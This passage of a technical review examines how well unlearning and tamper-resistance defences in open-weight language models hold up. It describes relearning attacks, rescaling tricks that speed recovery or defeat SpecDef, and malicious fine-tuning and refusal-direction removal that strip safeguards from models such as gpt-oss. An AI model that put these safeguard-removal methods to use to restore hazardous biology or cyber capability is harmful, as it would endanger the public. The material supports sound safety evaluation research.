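RMU's FRAG score was 0.19, less than half that of noise. FRAG is supposed to predict recovery, and the attack restored most of what RMU had suppressed while restoring nothing to the noisy models. After the attack, the model with stronger noise also had a lower cybersecurity score than the RMU model, at 53.5% against 55.2%. The order is therefore defensible as a prediction of recovery, but it would be badly misleading as a measure of which edit removed more, because before the attack RMU had lowered the cybersecurity score five times as much as the stronger noise had.

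The order may also be partly due to how FRAG is calculated. RMU changed only one of the seven grids of weights in each of three layers, while FRAG compares the edit with forget and retain patterns that cover the whole network. An edit confined to such a small area can overlap only slightly with either pattern, so the gap between the two overlaps must also be small. In an invented example, such an edit has an overlap of 0.020 with the forget pattern and 0.018 with the retain pattern. Its forget overlap is 11% larger than its retain overlap, but the gap is only 0.002. Noise with overlaps of 0.380 and 0.376 would have a gap twice as large, even though its forget overlap is only 1% larger.

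The correlations reported for FRAG do not test any of this, because the team excluded noise and broken models. They also left GradDiff out of the ranking for the 14-billion-parameter model, labelling the result degenerate. That label is hard to reconcile with the scores. GradDiff lowered the cybersecurity score to 24.5%, the level expected from guessing, but still scored 72.6% on MMLU, higher than Forget-Retain Pruning. The attack then raised the cybersecurity score by only 3 points. Taken at face value, this is the most durable edit in the table, and it has the lowest FRAG. The model may have learned to fail on anything that resembles cybersecurity text, which fine-tuning on retain data would not necessarily undo. An attack with forget data would better test whether the knowledge was still there.

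### Holding one factor equal at a time

The random-noise control accounts for weight distance, but a durable edit may also differ from other edits in how much it damaged the model, how deeply the model forgot, or how many weights it removed. Chen and colleagues ran four more comparisons on TOFU with the one-billion-parameter Llama model, each designed to hold one of these factors roughly equal. They attacked the models by fine-tuning them for one epoch on the forget and retain data together.

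Forget-Retain Pruning usually leaves this model with a utility of about 0.41, compared with 0.58 for RMU, so the pruned model might resist relearning only because it is too damaged to learn quickly. The team tested this first by varying the strength of both methods and comparing models with similar utility. The table gives the rise in extraction strength (ES) after the attack.

| Utility, approximate | Share of authors forgotten | RMU: rise in ES | Forget-Retain Pruning: rise in ES |
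|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1% | 0.486 | 0.101 |
| 0.52 | 5% | 0.279 | 0.086 |
| 0.52 | 10% | 0.304 | 0.156 |
| 0.45 | 5% | 0.263 | 0.056 |
| 0.45 | 10% | 0.228 | 0.075 |
| 0.38 | 5% | 0.257 | 0.053 |

Pruned models recovered less in every row, so damage alone does not explain their resistance. But matching the models on utility made the advantage much smaller. With a tenth of the authors forgotten and each method at its usual setting, RMU's rise was 11 times that of Forget-Retain Pruning (0.644 against 0.059). At a utility of 0.52, it was only about twice as large. The models at 0.52 are also the closest to what a developer might release, since the never-learned reference has a utility of 0.593 and few developers would accept a model at 0.38.

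The RMU model recovered far more than the pruned model, even though its ES before the attack was slightly lower (0.056 versus 0.062). The pruned model's smaller recovery therefore doesn't seem to be explained by it having lost more knowledge before the attack, although the two models also differ in utility.

The last two comparisons are between Forget-Retain Pruning and Selective Pruning, first with the same share of MLP weights removed and then at nearly the same L2 distance. The table lists the models from both comparisons together.

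| Method | MLP weights removed | L2 distance | ES before attack | Utility | Rise in ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Pruning | 2.5% | 86.3 | 0.274 | 0.539 | 0.173 |
| Selective Pruning | 5% | 120.1 | 0.131 | 0.499 | 0.144 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 1.5% | 89.1 | 0.090 | 0.483 | 0.079 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 2.5% | 105.2 | 0.068 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 4% | 122.8 | 0.054 | 0.366 | 0.049 |
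| Forget-Retain Pruning | 5% | 133.6 | 0.050 | 0.315 | 0.043 |

When both methods removed 2.5% of the weights, ES rose by 0.173 for Selective Pruning and 0.067 for Forget-Retain Pruning, so the amount of pruning cannot fully explain the difference. Distance cannot fully explain it either, since the models at distances of 86.3 and 89.1 also recovered by very different amounts. However, Forget-Retain Pruning damaged utility more in each of these pairs, so the objection that the first comparison was meant to answer applies again.

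Comparing Selective Pruning at 5% with Forget-Retain Pruning at 1.5% avoids most of this difficulty, although the team did not highlight this pairing. The two models have nearly equal utility, 0.499 and 0.483. The Forget-Retain model lost fewer than a third as many weights, moved a shorter distance and had forgotten more before the attack, yet its ES rose by only 0.079, compared with 0.144 for the Selective Pruning model. Distance and the amount of pruning would both predict a larger rise for the Forget-Retain model.

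Chen and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from where the edit is made. Their evidence supports this, but Selective Pruning removes whole neurons while Forget-Retain Pruning removes individual weights, so the finer cut might matter more than the rule for choosing the weights. Both methods also choose what to remove by comparing forget and retain activity, so a comparison with random pruning of the same size is needed to show how much the targeting itself contributes. The advantage was much smaller on real news articles from MUSE, where a seven-billion-parameter model's ES rose by 0.067 after Forget-Retain Pruning and 0.072 after Selective Pruning, and Forget-Retain Pruning again left the lower utility. The attack in that test used only retain data.

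### Noise followed by repair

Random noise alone removes nothing unless it breaks the model, but it can do more if the developer trains the model afterwards. Siddiqui and colleagues did this with Weight Distortion, one of the two most resistant methods in their tests on image classifiers, using Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02. For a network with 11 million parameters, the formula for matched noise gives a distance of about 66 from the original weights before that training begins.

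This noise is as indiscriminate as the noise in the language-model experiment, so any selectivity has to come from the repair on the retain set. But when Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned on the retain set alone, without noise or any pressure on the size of the weights, the model failed to forget.

Tran and Woo (2026) report numbers for a similar comparison in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*. Their method trains on the retain set and blends a small amount of freshly drawn random weights into the model at every step. They tested it on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with a random 30% of the training images as the forget set.

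| Model | Accuracy on retained images | Accuracy on forgotten images |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forgotten images | 93.0% | 47.0% |
| Fine-tuned on retained images | 88.8% | 60.9% |
| Fine-tuned on retained images, with noise | 88.1% | 50.8% |

The two fine-tuned models are about equally good on the retained images. Without noise, the model still recognises the forgotten images nearly 14 points more often than a model retrained without them. With noise, the difference is less than 4 points. The noise therefore reduces recognition of the forgotten images, though a score close to the retrained model's does not by itself prove that the information is gone.

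Tran and Woo also measured relearning by adding up, over the steps of an attack, how far the model's error on the forgotten data was above its eventual minimum. A larger total means slower relearning. Image classifiers with the noise component generally had high totals, but the result reversed for Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Adding noise to ESD, an existing unlearning method, reduced unwanted images, with the nudity score on a set of risky prompts falling from 0.413 to 0.224, but made relearning slightly faster, with the total falling from 538.0 to 524.1. Noise had the same two effects on a second method, SalUn. Tran and Woo suggest that the optimiser, Adam, is responsible, since their theory assumes plain gradient descent. The differences in the relearning totals are small, at 3% or less, but they do not support the idea that noise makes every unlearning method more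 durable.

In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) add random noise to a model's activations during unlearning so that a forgotten term in a harmless question does not disrupt the answer. This use of activation noise addresses a different problem and is not a substitute for noise in the weights.

### UNDO and the size of the dose

For language models, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, combined damage and repair in a method called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. They start with ordinary unlearning, which gives a suppressed model that behaves well but relearns quickly. They then damage a copy of it by replacing its weights with

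θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

where N is a set of random weights like those of an untrained network. The constant α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with both constants at 1 the model starts again from random weights. Finally, they repair the damaged copy by distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Here the damaged copy learns from the suppressed model. Because the suppressed model performs badly on the forgotten material, its outputs offer little from which to rebuild that ability.

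Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on two small models trained for the purpose. One had learned English and Korean and had to lose Korean. The other had learned arithmetic and had to lose multiplication and division. They varied α from 0.1 to 0.8 with β fixed at 0.1, and continued the distillation until the model recovered at least 95% of the suppressed model's performance on retained tasks or had gone once through the pretraining data. They then attacked it with 500 steps of fine-tuning on forget data, tried ten learning rates and kept the most damaging result at each point. Their robustness score places each model on a scale between the suppressed model and one trained on filtered data:

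robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

where P is performance on the forgotten task. A score of 0 means UNDO added nothing, and 1 means that the model relearned no more than one trained without the material.

Robustness rose with α in both settings. For Korean it rose roughly linearly, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For arithmetic, the improvement was substantial only once α reached about 0.55. Higher α also damaged the model more, so repairing it took more training. At α = 0.6, recovering the retained abilities took about 35% of the original pretraining data for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. At its strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the computation.

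A result that strengthens with the dose is better evidence than a comparison between one treated and one untreated model. But α changes the amount of damage and, through it, the amount of repair, so the curve alone cannot separate their effects. In another experiment, the team distilled the outputs of a model that had never learned the material into the original, undamaged weights. The resulting model still relearned quickly, so a long repair without damage to the weights is not enough to slow relearning.

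Lee and colleagues report that shrinking the weights without adding random noise can also work. Changing β had much less effect than changing α. In their test on hazardous knowledge, they applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about two billion parameters, using α = 0.25 and β = 0, which reduces every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. Distillation then made the models more resistant to relearning the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material, whether they had first been suppressed with RMU or with a method that trains towards maximum uncertainty.

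That improvement came with an average drop of 4.88% on MMLU. UNDO's trade-off between resistance and MMLU was about the same as other methods', whereas in the Korean and arithmetic tests it was clearly better. The team suspects the repair was too short. It used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion in Gemma's original training, and larger values of α left damage that this amount of training could not undo. A developer with the original data and more computation might do better, but that remains a prediction.

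Lee and colleagues also used the same kind of damage in an attack. In some runs they slightly shrank and perturbed the weights, with α = 0.05, before fine-tuning on hazardous material. Models defended with RepNoise resisted other attacks better than this one. The slight damage may have disrupted the defence more than the underlying knowledge, which the fine-tuning then restored.

### Noise alone and noise with repair as controls

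These results mean that "compare the edit with random noise" could describe two different experiments. In one, the tester only adds noise, at a dose that leaves the model working. The tester can then confirm before any attack that the knowledge is still there, so if a proposed measure of durability gives the noisy model a good score, the measure is faulty. In the other, the tester adds noise and then repairs the model. This is a crude unlearning method, so a good score may be correct.

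| Control edit | What it shares with the safety edit | What it means if the control does equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | L2 distance | The measure is rewarding distance, or little recovery after little removal |
| Repair alone | Extra training on retain data | The extra training explains the result |
| Noise, then repair | General damage and the extra training | Targeting the forget data added nothing, though the knowledge may have gone |

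Noise with repair matters most when the safety edit includes long training on harmless data. Suppose a developer prunes weights linked to hazardous biology and then retrains the model for a week. The pruned model may be durable because the developer chose the right weights, or because the pruning did general damage and the retraining rebuilt everything except the hazardous material. Noise alone cannot separate these explanations because it involves no retraining. The control model needs the same week of training on the same data. Because retraining moves the weights again, the tester should match the two models' distances from the original both before and after it.

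A relearning attack that uses only retain data is much the same operation as the repair stage of Weight Distortion, so attacking a noisy model turns the noise-alone control into the noise-with-repair control. This may be why the cybersecurity scores of Chen and colleagues' noisy models fell under attack while MMLU rose. The effect was small with modest noise and one epoch of fine-tuning, but with more noise and longer training the attack could remove knowledge that the noise had left in place. For the noise-alone control, only the scores before the attack show whether the noise removed any knowledge.

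Noise with repair has no known correct answer of this kind, so the tester has to compare it with a reference model that never learned the material, under the same attack, before using it to judge a safety edit. Siddiqui and colleagues' Weight Distortion model at first scored slightly below the reference on the forgotten aeroplane pictures but rose above it under attack, so even this heavy damage had left some trace of them.

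## Models that behave the same but relearn at different speeds

Random noise changes a model's answers at least slightly, but a function-preserving rescaling can move the weights just as far from the original model in L2 distance without changing any output. The rescaling removes no knowledge, yet it can change how quickly an attacker restores a capability.

### Rescaling an attention head

An attention head controls how much each position in a text draws on every other position. It multiplies the activations at each position by two sets of weights, W_Q and W_K, which gives a query q and a key k for that position. The score between two positions is the dot product of one position's query and the other's key. If someone multiplies the query weights by a factor a and divides the key weights by a, the factors cancel:

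(a · q) · (k / a) = q · k

Every score stays the same, and so does everything the model goes on to compute from the scores.

The weights themselves have moved. A query weight w becomes a · w, which is a change of (a − 1) · w, and each key weight changes by (1/a − 1) times its old value. Squaring these changes and adding them up gives

L2² = (a − 1)² · ‖W_Q‖² + (1/a − 1)² · ‖W_K‖²

where ‖W‖ is the norm of W, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If both norms are 10 and a is 8, L2² is 4,900 + 76.6, so the distance is about 70.5, well over twice as far as RMU moved the whole 14-billion-parameter model. A larger factor would give any distance a developer wanted to report.

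Rescaling could also mislead a reviewer who looks for a loss barrier. In the mixture halfway between the original and the rescaled model, the query weights are 4.5 times their original size and the key weights are 0.5625 times theirs. These factors no longer cancel, so every attention score is about 2.5 times its original size. The mixture would probably have a higher loss than either model, so the reviewer could find a barrier between two models that give identical answers.

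### Why the training speed changes

Gradient descent works on the individual weights, and their sizes affect how far each step moves the output. Take a head with one query weight and one key weight, both equal to 1, so that the score is s = q · k. The gradient for q is the gradient for s multiplied by k, and the gradient for k is the gradient for s multiplied by q. A small step with learning rate η therefore changes the score by about

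Δs ≈ −η · (∂L/∂s) · (q² + k²)

In the original head, q² + k² is 2. After rescaling with a = 8, the weights are 8 and 0.125, and q² + k² is about 64. The two heads behave identically before training, but the first step moves the rescaled head's score 32 times as far.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for plain gradient descent. Rescaling by *a* has the same effect as keeping the original weights but dividing the queries' learning rate by *a*² and multiplying the keys' by *a*². With *a* = 8, the key weights learn 64 times as fast and the query weights 1/64 as fast. An attacker could get the same result by setting separate learning rates for queries and keys, but would not find it by searching over a single learning rate. Faster learning does not always help the attacker, because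 the steps can overshoot.

The rule does not apply directly to AdamW, which largely evens out differences in gradient size. If every weight moves by roughly the same amount at each step, the change in the score depends on q + k, which rescaling raises from 2 to about 8.1. In this simple case, rescaling would make the first step change the score about 4 times as much under AdamW, compared with 32 times as much under plain gradient descent.

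### The limit on guarantees

Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that an attack will need at least B steps, and bases B on some measurement of the released model. If rescaling does not alter the measurement, every rescaled version of the model gets the same guarantee. The guarantee has to be true of all of them, including the one that relearns fastest:

B ≤ the smallest T(a), over all a

where T(a) is the number of steps the attack needs on the version rescaled by a. Rosati and colleagues make this argument about mutual information, the quantity Deeb and Roger used to define full removal. It applies equally to a WMDP score or any other test of the model's answers. L2 distance escapes the argument only because rescaling alters it.

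In a small experiment, researchers rescaled a language model with 14 million parameters by six factors between 1/4 and 8, then trained each version on the same 128 random associations in the same order. The versions needed between 865 and 1,825 steps to reach the same loss, so a guarantee covering all six could not exceed 865 steps. The experiment used one random seed and measured only memorisation.

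A guarantee of this kind could still be useful if even the fastest version were slow. To show that this isn't true in general, the team constructed a model that has no information about the task but recovers in one step. The input x is +1 or −1, the correct answer is x itself, and the model's output is w · x, where w is its only weight for this task. The developer releases the model with w = 0, so its output is always zero, and neither the output nor the weight contains any information about the answers. The loss is ½(w − 1)², the gradient at w = 0 is −1, and one step with a learning rate of 1 takes w to 1, where every answer is correct. This is possible even if the harmful data was filtered out completely, and a second weight could handle a useful task without being affected.

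One such example refutes a guarantee meant for every model, but it is weak evidence of how fast a language model could learn hazardous biology. The model in the example is missing only one number, and its input already contains the answer. A model that never learned thousands of unrelated facts has to get each one from somewhere, and rescaling can't supply them.

How fast a model relearns a task can depend strongly on how an edit removed the information. Suppose a model with two weights outputs u · v · x on the same task. The releases (u, v) = (0, 1) and (0, 0) both output zero for every x. One gradient step from (0, 1) restores the task, but gradient descent never moves from (0, 0) because both gradients are zero. An attacker could still escape (0, 0) by nudging the weights slightly.

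The team also used a real language model to test a release with no information. They froze a model with 160 million parameters, added a small classifier for four kinds of news story, and set one of the classifier's layers to zero, so that its answers did not depend on the story. They then multiplied the frozen layer just before the zeroed one by a factor s and trained only the zeroed layer. All the versions gave identical outputs at release. With s = 1, the classifier typically reached 70% accuracy after one step. With s = 0.02 it needed about 306 steps, and with s = 0.015 it did not reach 70% within 500 steps on any of five seeds. Dividing the learning rate by s² restores the original speed exactly, so the apparent resistance came only from a badly matched learning rate. But for s = 0.02 the matching rate is 250, far outside the range that most testers would search.

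The order of training can cause the opposite mismatch, where information survives but hardly affects the model's answers. In another of the team's examples, a harmful example sets a weight to +0.5 or −0.5 depending on its label, and each later safe example halves the weight. After ten safe examples, the weight is about 0.0005 in size and the model's output is close to zero, but the label can still be read from the weight's sign. Each additional safe example slows relearning by raising the starting loss, while the information in the weight stays the same.

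### Re-testing the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues applied the rescaling to two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, one unfiltered and one strictly filtered. O'Brien and colleagues had found that the strictly filtered model learned hazardous biology much more slowly. The new attack trained all the weights on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions and held out 100 for testing. It used plain SGD at a single learning rate for 293 steps, with three seeds that changed only the order of the questions. The table gives the mean final accuracy and the median number of steps before training accuracy first reached 60%.

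| Model | Factor a | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling the filtered model raised its final training accuracy by almost 11 points, to the level of the unfiltered model. Because the original and rescaled versions gave the same answers before the attack, the improvement must come from how the attack ran. Part of the filtered model's slowness in this test therefore came from how its weights were scaled, which an attacker can change in a single pass over the query and key weights.

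The table does not establish the paper's stronger suggestion that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once scaling is taken into account. On held-out questions, which better test what the model can do beyond the training material, the rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one, compared with almost 15 points below before rescaling. With only 100 held-out questions, the remaining 6-point gap could be due to chance, but so could part of the improvement.

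The comparison also favours the paper's conclusion because only the filtered model gets a rescaling that speeds it up. The unfiltered model is tested at its original scale and at one that slows it down. If a = 8 would also speed up the unfiltered model, the gap between the two might reopen. The paper's argument about guarantees supports comparing the fastest version of each model.

The slowed unfiltered model may have been damaged as well as slowed. O'Brien and colleagues measured the unfiltered model at 52.8% on the full set of biology questions before any attack, while the slowed version finished at 42.7% on the held-out questions. Differences in scoring and the small test set may explain some of that drop. But a factor of 1/24 makes the effective learning rate for the query weights 576 times as high, so updates could easily overshoot. The team reports no utility scores for these runs,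 so it is hard to tell whether the model resisted the attack or was damaged by it.

The type of attack also limits the result. The attack was a brief fine-tuning run on multiple-choice questions, which can teach shortcuts such as choosing the longest answer, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained for far longer on hazardous papers. The result comes from an October 2026 preprint, with the code planned for release on publication.

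The re-test concerns only how fast the models relearn, so it does not affect the Wikipedia experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, which is the better evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge in the first place.

### A scrubbed model slower than the reference

The team tested unlearning on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model with two layers. They trained it to sort news stories into four classes, then scrubbed two of them, World and Business. The scrub pushed the model's activations on World and Business stories towards its activations on randomly chosen stories from the other two classes, while further training preserved accuracy on those other classes. The attack then retrained the whole model on the scrubbed classes until it reached 75% accuracy and a set loss. For each model, the team used the fastest result from three learning rates.

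| Model | Accuracy on scrubbed classes | Accuracy on kept classes | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all four classes | 91.7% | 82.4% | 0 |
| Scrubbed, three seeds | 53.4% | 96.3% | 252 |
| Never trained on the task | about 50% | 34.1% | 75 |
| Random weights | 50.0% | 21.7% | more than 1,000 |
| Scrubbed, one seed | – | – | 280 |
| Same model rescaled, a = 32 | unchanged | unchanged | 25 |

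Before rescaling, the scrub passed every test described so far in this section. Accuracy was high on the kept classes and close to the 50% expected from guessing between two on the scrubbed classes. Simple classifiers trained on the last layer's activations extracted slightly less about the scrubbed classes than they did from a network with random weights. The scrubbed model also took more than three times as many steps to recover as the model never trained on the task, so its excess over a never-learned reference would be negative for much of the attack. Rescaling then cut recovery in one run from 280 steps to 25 without changing any of the model's answers.

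Neither number shows whether the scrub removed the information. A model with only general pretraining learns these classes in about 75 steps, so fast recovery doesn't necessarily mean that hidden knowledge remained. Recovery may have taken 252 steps because the scrub left the activations in a state that made training harder. Comparing against a reference model that never learned the classes is only valid if both models are about equally easy to train, and here they probably were not.

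The reference is also a poor match for the scrubbed model. It had learned none of the task, so its accuracy on the kept classes was 34.1%, compared with 96.3% for the scrubbed model. The team tried the large rescaling on one scrubbed seed and did not report it for the reference, which might also have recovered faster after rescaling. Still, the result shows that recovering more slowly than the reference does not prove removal, even when the scrubbed model works well.

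### Slowing training on purpose

If the scale of the weights affects how fast an attack works, a developer might use it as a defence. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, preprint, February 2026) introduces SpecDef, a method that does this by raising the curvature of the loss, which forces the attacker to take small steps.

SpecDef picks a few weight matrices and multiplies their largest singular values by a constant α. These values measure how strongly a matrix can stretch its input. SpecDef then inserts an extra layer after each matrix to cancel the added stretching, which leaves the outputs unchanged but raises the curvature. SpecDef doesn't remove knowledge, so the team applied it to a Llama model with eight billion parameters after unlearning the hazardous biology with another method, ELM. With α at 10,000, AdamW attacks at all five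 learning rates made the model diverge. The team defined divergence as a doubling of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Before any attack, general benchmark scores changed by no more than 1 point, even with α at a billion.

The team concedes that the protection is easy to remove for anyone who knows about it. An attacker can multiply each stretched matrix by its cancelling layer to recover the original matrix. Even if a developer hid the cancelling layers, the attacker could spread the stretching over additional layers. Spreading a multiplier of α over k layers reduces it to the k-th root of α in each, so a multiplier of a billion spread over four layers becomes about 178 in each. In a test on one stretched layer of the Llama model, adding three layers was enough to undo a multiplier of a billion, and the model scored above 60% on the biology questions within 30 steps.

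The attack takes more resources when every layer is stretched. On a model with 360 million parameters, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required a model about four times as large, and undoing a multiplier of 10 million required one about ten times as large. The team proves that the extra resources grow only in proportion to the number of added layers, and concludes that controlling the speed of training cannot secure a model against a capable attacker. They think it could still help prevent users from removing safeguards by accident. But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people download open-weight models.

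Rosati and colleagues cite another of their papers, from 2026, on controlling curvature only for particular kinds of data. They say its guarantees hold under specified assumptions about the attack. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tries to surround a safe model with a region where the harmful loss is nearly flat, so that gradients are too small to move the model far.

### Results with AdamW

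In the February paper, Rosati and colleagues also used rescaling to attack existing defences. They applied SpecDef to 20 layers of each defended model and ran the same relearning attack with and without SpecDef. They set α to only 10, which raises the curvature without making training diverge. The experiments used AdamW unless stated otherwise, so they help show whether the effect is limited to plain SGD. The table gives the number of steps needed to pass 60% on the WMDP biology questions.

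| Model | Unscaled | Rescaled, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 100 | 20 |
| RMU | not in 510 | 23 |
| RepNoise | not in 510 | 26 |
| NPO | not in 510 | 73 |
| GradDiff | not in 510 | 196 |

After rescaling, the RMU model relearned almost as quickly as the undefended one. TAR also weakened, but at least one of its runs diverged and its average score reached only 51%.

Rescaling was probably not essential to these successes. When the team varied the learning rate instead, RMU stayed below 60% for 510 steps at a rate of 0.000001. At 0.000005, RMU passed 60% in about 40 steps and TAR in about 126. The unscaled figures in the table closely resemble those for the lowest learning rate, so a tester might get much of the gain from rescaling just by raising the rate.

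*Deep Ignorance* also reports AdamW results for its strictly filtered model. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the model's score rose from 40.8% to only 47.6% in 510 steps. At 0.00003, it passed 60% after about 126 steps, with no rescaling. It also passed 60% at the lower rate, in around 200 steps, when the team averaged the gradient over more examples before each update. These runs confirm that an adaptive optimiser can teach the filtered model quickly, but the paper gives no matching step counts for the unfiltered twin, so we can't tell how much filtering slows an attacker. To find out, a tester would have to run AdamW on both models and search over learning rates and rescalings for each.

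### Rescaling as a privacy defence

Developers can also use these symmetries to protect the data that a model has forgotten. An attacker who has the model from both before and after unlearning can compare the weights, and the difference often resembles the gradient of the forgotten examples. From that, the attacker may be able to tell which examples were forgotten, or even reconstruct them. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, try to hide this signal by moving the weights in ways that preserve the model's predictions. They choose the move that minimises

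(squared gradients on the forget set) − β · (squared distance from the starting weights)

while keeping the loss on retain data nearly constant. The constant β sets how strongly the method favours a long move. In the main version, each layer can change only in directions that the retain data barely use, so outputs on other data may change. This makes it looser than the exact rescaling of an attention head.

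Maheri and colleagues tested WARP with six unlearning methods on image classifiers. They report that it reduced attackers' advantage in identifying forgotten examples by up to 64% when the attackers saw only the model's outputs, and by up to 92% when they had the weights. WARP is a defence against leaks of training data, and these results don't directly measure relearning. But it deliberately increases L2 distance and shrinks the forget-set gradients that drive the first steps of a relearning attack. A developer who applied it to a language model could therefore report a large L2 distance and slow initial relearning, and a reviewer who didn't know about the extra step might wrongly attribute both to the removal of knowledge.

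## What release reviews ask for, and which controls to add

A developer who has unlearned hazardous biology from a model has no agreed way to prove it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report whose text dates from July 2025, reviewed the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. OpenAI and Meta have each assessed open-weight releases under their own risk frameworks.

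### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

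Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, the team also trained it to use a web browser and gave it public and internal question sets, including the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry. They also trained gpt-oss to find errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions and kept the professional-level puzzles for testing.

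The team then compared the fine-tuned model with two baselines. The first was o3, a closed model whose capabilities OpenAI already considered tolerable because it had judged them to be below "High" in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was a group of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all of which an attacker could already download.

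The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and scored lower than o3 on the other three. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Fine-tuning barely improved its hacking, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss on those tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models without significantly advancing them. They write that these results contributed to the decision to release the model, along with threat models and available safeguards.

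The team did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so those models' scores understate what an attacker could get from them. The uneven comparison makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so it does not undermine the conclusion that the release added little.

The cybersecurity result is harder to interpret because gpt-oss may have had little more hacking ability to bring out, or the training may not have been good enough to do so. The team tried other methods, including training on successful solutions from another model, and none added more than four percentage points. But they had no positive control, such as a model whose known hacking skills had been suppressed. In biology, the attack clearly worked, at least on refusals. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused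 to answer them, and the fine-tuned model scored above human experts.

Wallace and colleagues estimate that 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle would raise the success rate to 75%. An attacker searching public code for flaws could try that many times, but one attacking a live system probably couldn't without being noticed.

The study includes a rough version of the filtered-twin comparison. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half. The team trained gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had no such cut, to stop refusing, then compared them. Their biology scores were similar, so halving the data seems to have had little effect. This is weak evidence about filtering in general, because the two models differ in other ways and gpt-oss was still trained on the other half of the data.

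Wallace and colleagues asked how dangerous gpt-oss could become. They used no control edit, and their question didn't require one. If a model stays below the danger threshold after a determined attack, it hardly matters whether its remaining knowledge survived an edit or came from the attack. A control edit is needed when the original model is above the threshold and the developer relies on unlearning to bring it below. The release then depends on the knowledge being gone, and an attack that both teaches and recovers knowledge cannot test that by itself.

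More releases may come to depend on such claims. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues, and suggest that safe releases will then need new methods, including defences like TAR. They also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to existing models, since small increases could still add up to a dangerous level.

### What other developers report

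Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten language-model families, each from a different organisation, and six image and video generators. Each language-model family was its organisation's most downloaded 2025 family, according to figures from October of that year. Only gpt-oss came with a report of a tampering test. None of the sixteen sets of documents mentioned training for tamper resistance. The documents for six of the ten language-model families mentioned choosing training data for safety, at lengths from a sentence or two to a dedicated section. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may run a test without publishing it.

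*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps in three large developers' disclosures. Meta reported assessing its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba published a brief test of how often Qwen-2.5 complied with harmful requests, apparently with the model's safeguards in place. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1 or its other models.

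The toolkit measures how much dangerous capability a model's safeguards suppress. It multiplies the model's accuracy on WMDP by the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. This product is the model's effective dangerous capability. The toolkit then strips the safeguards, either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by removing the pattern of activations associated with refusal, and calculates the product again. The difference is the safety gap. For example, if a model has 70% accuracy and complies with 10% of requests, the product is 7%. If stripping the safeguards raises compliance to 90% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the product becomes 63% and the gap is 56 percentage points. In the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, the gap grew with model size.

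A small gap between the scores before and after stripping can mislead a reviewer, just as low recovery can when an edit removed little in the first place. A knowledgeable model with no safeguards complies both before and after stripping, so its gap is close to zero. A report should therefore give the score after stripping as well as the gap.

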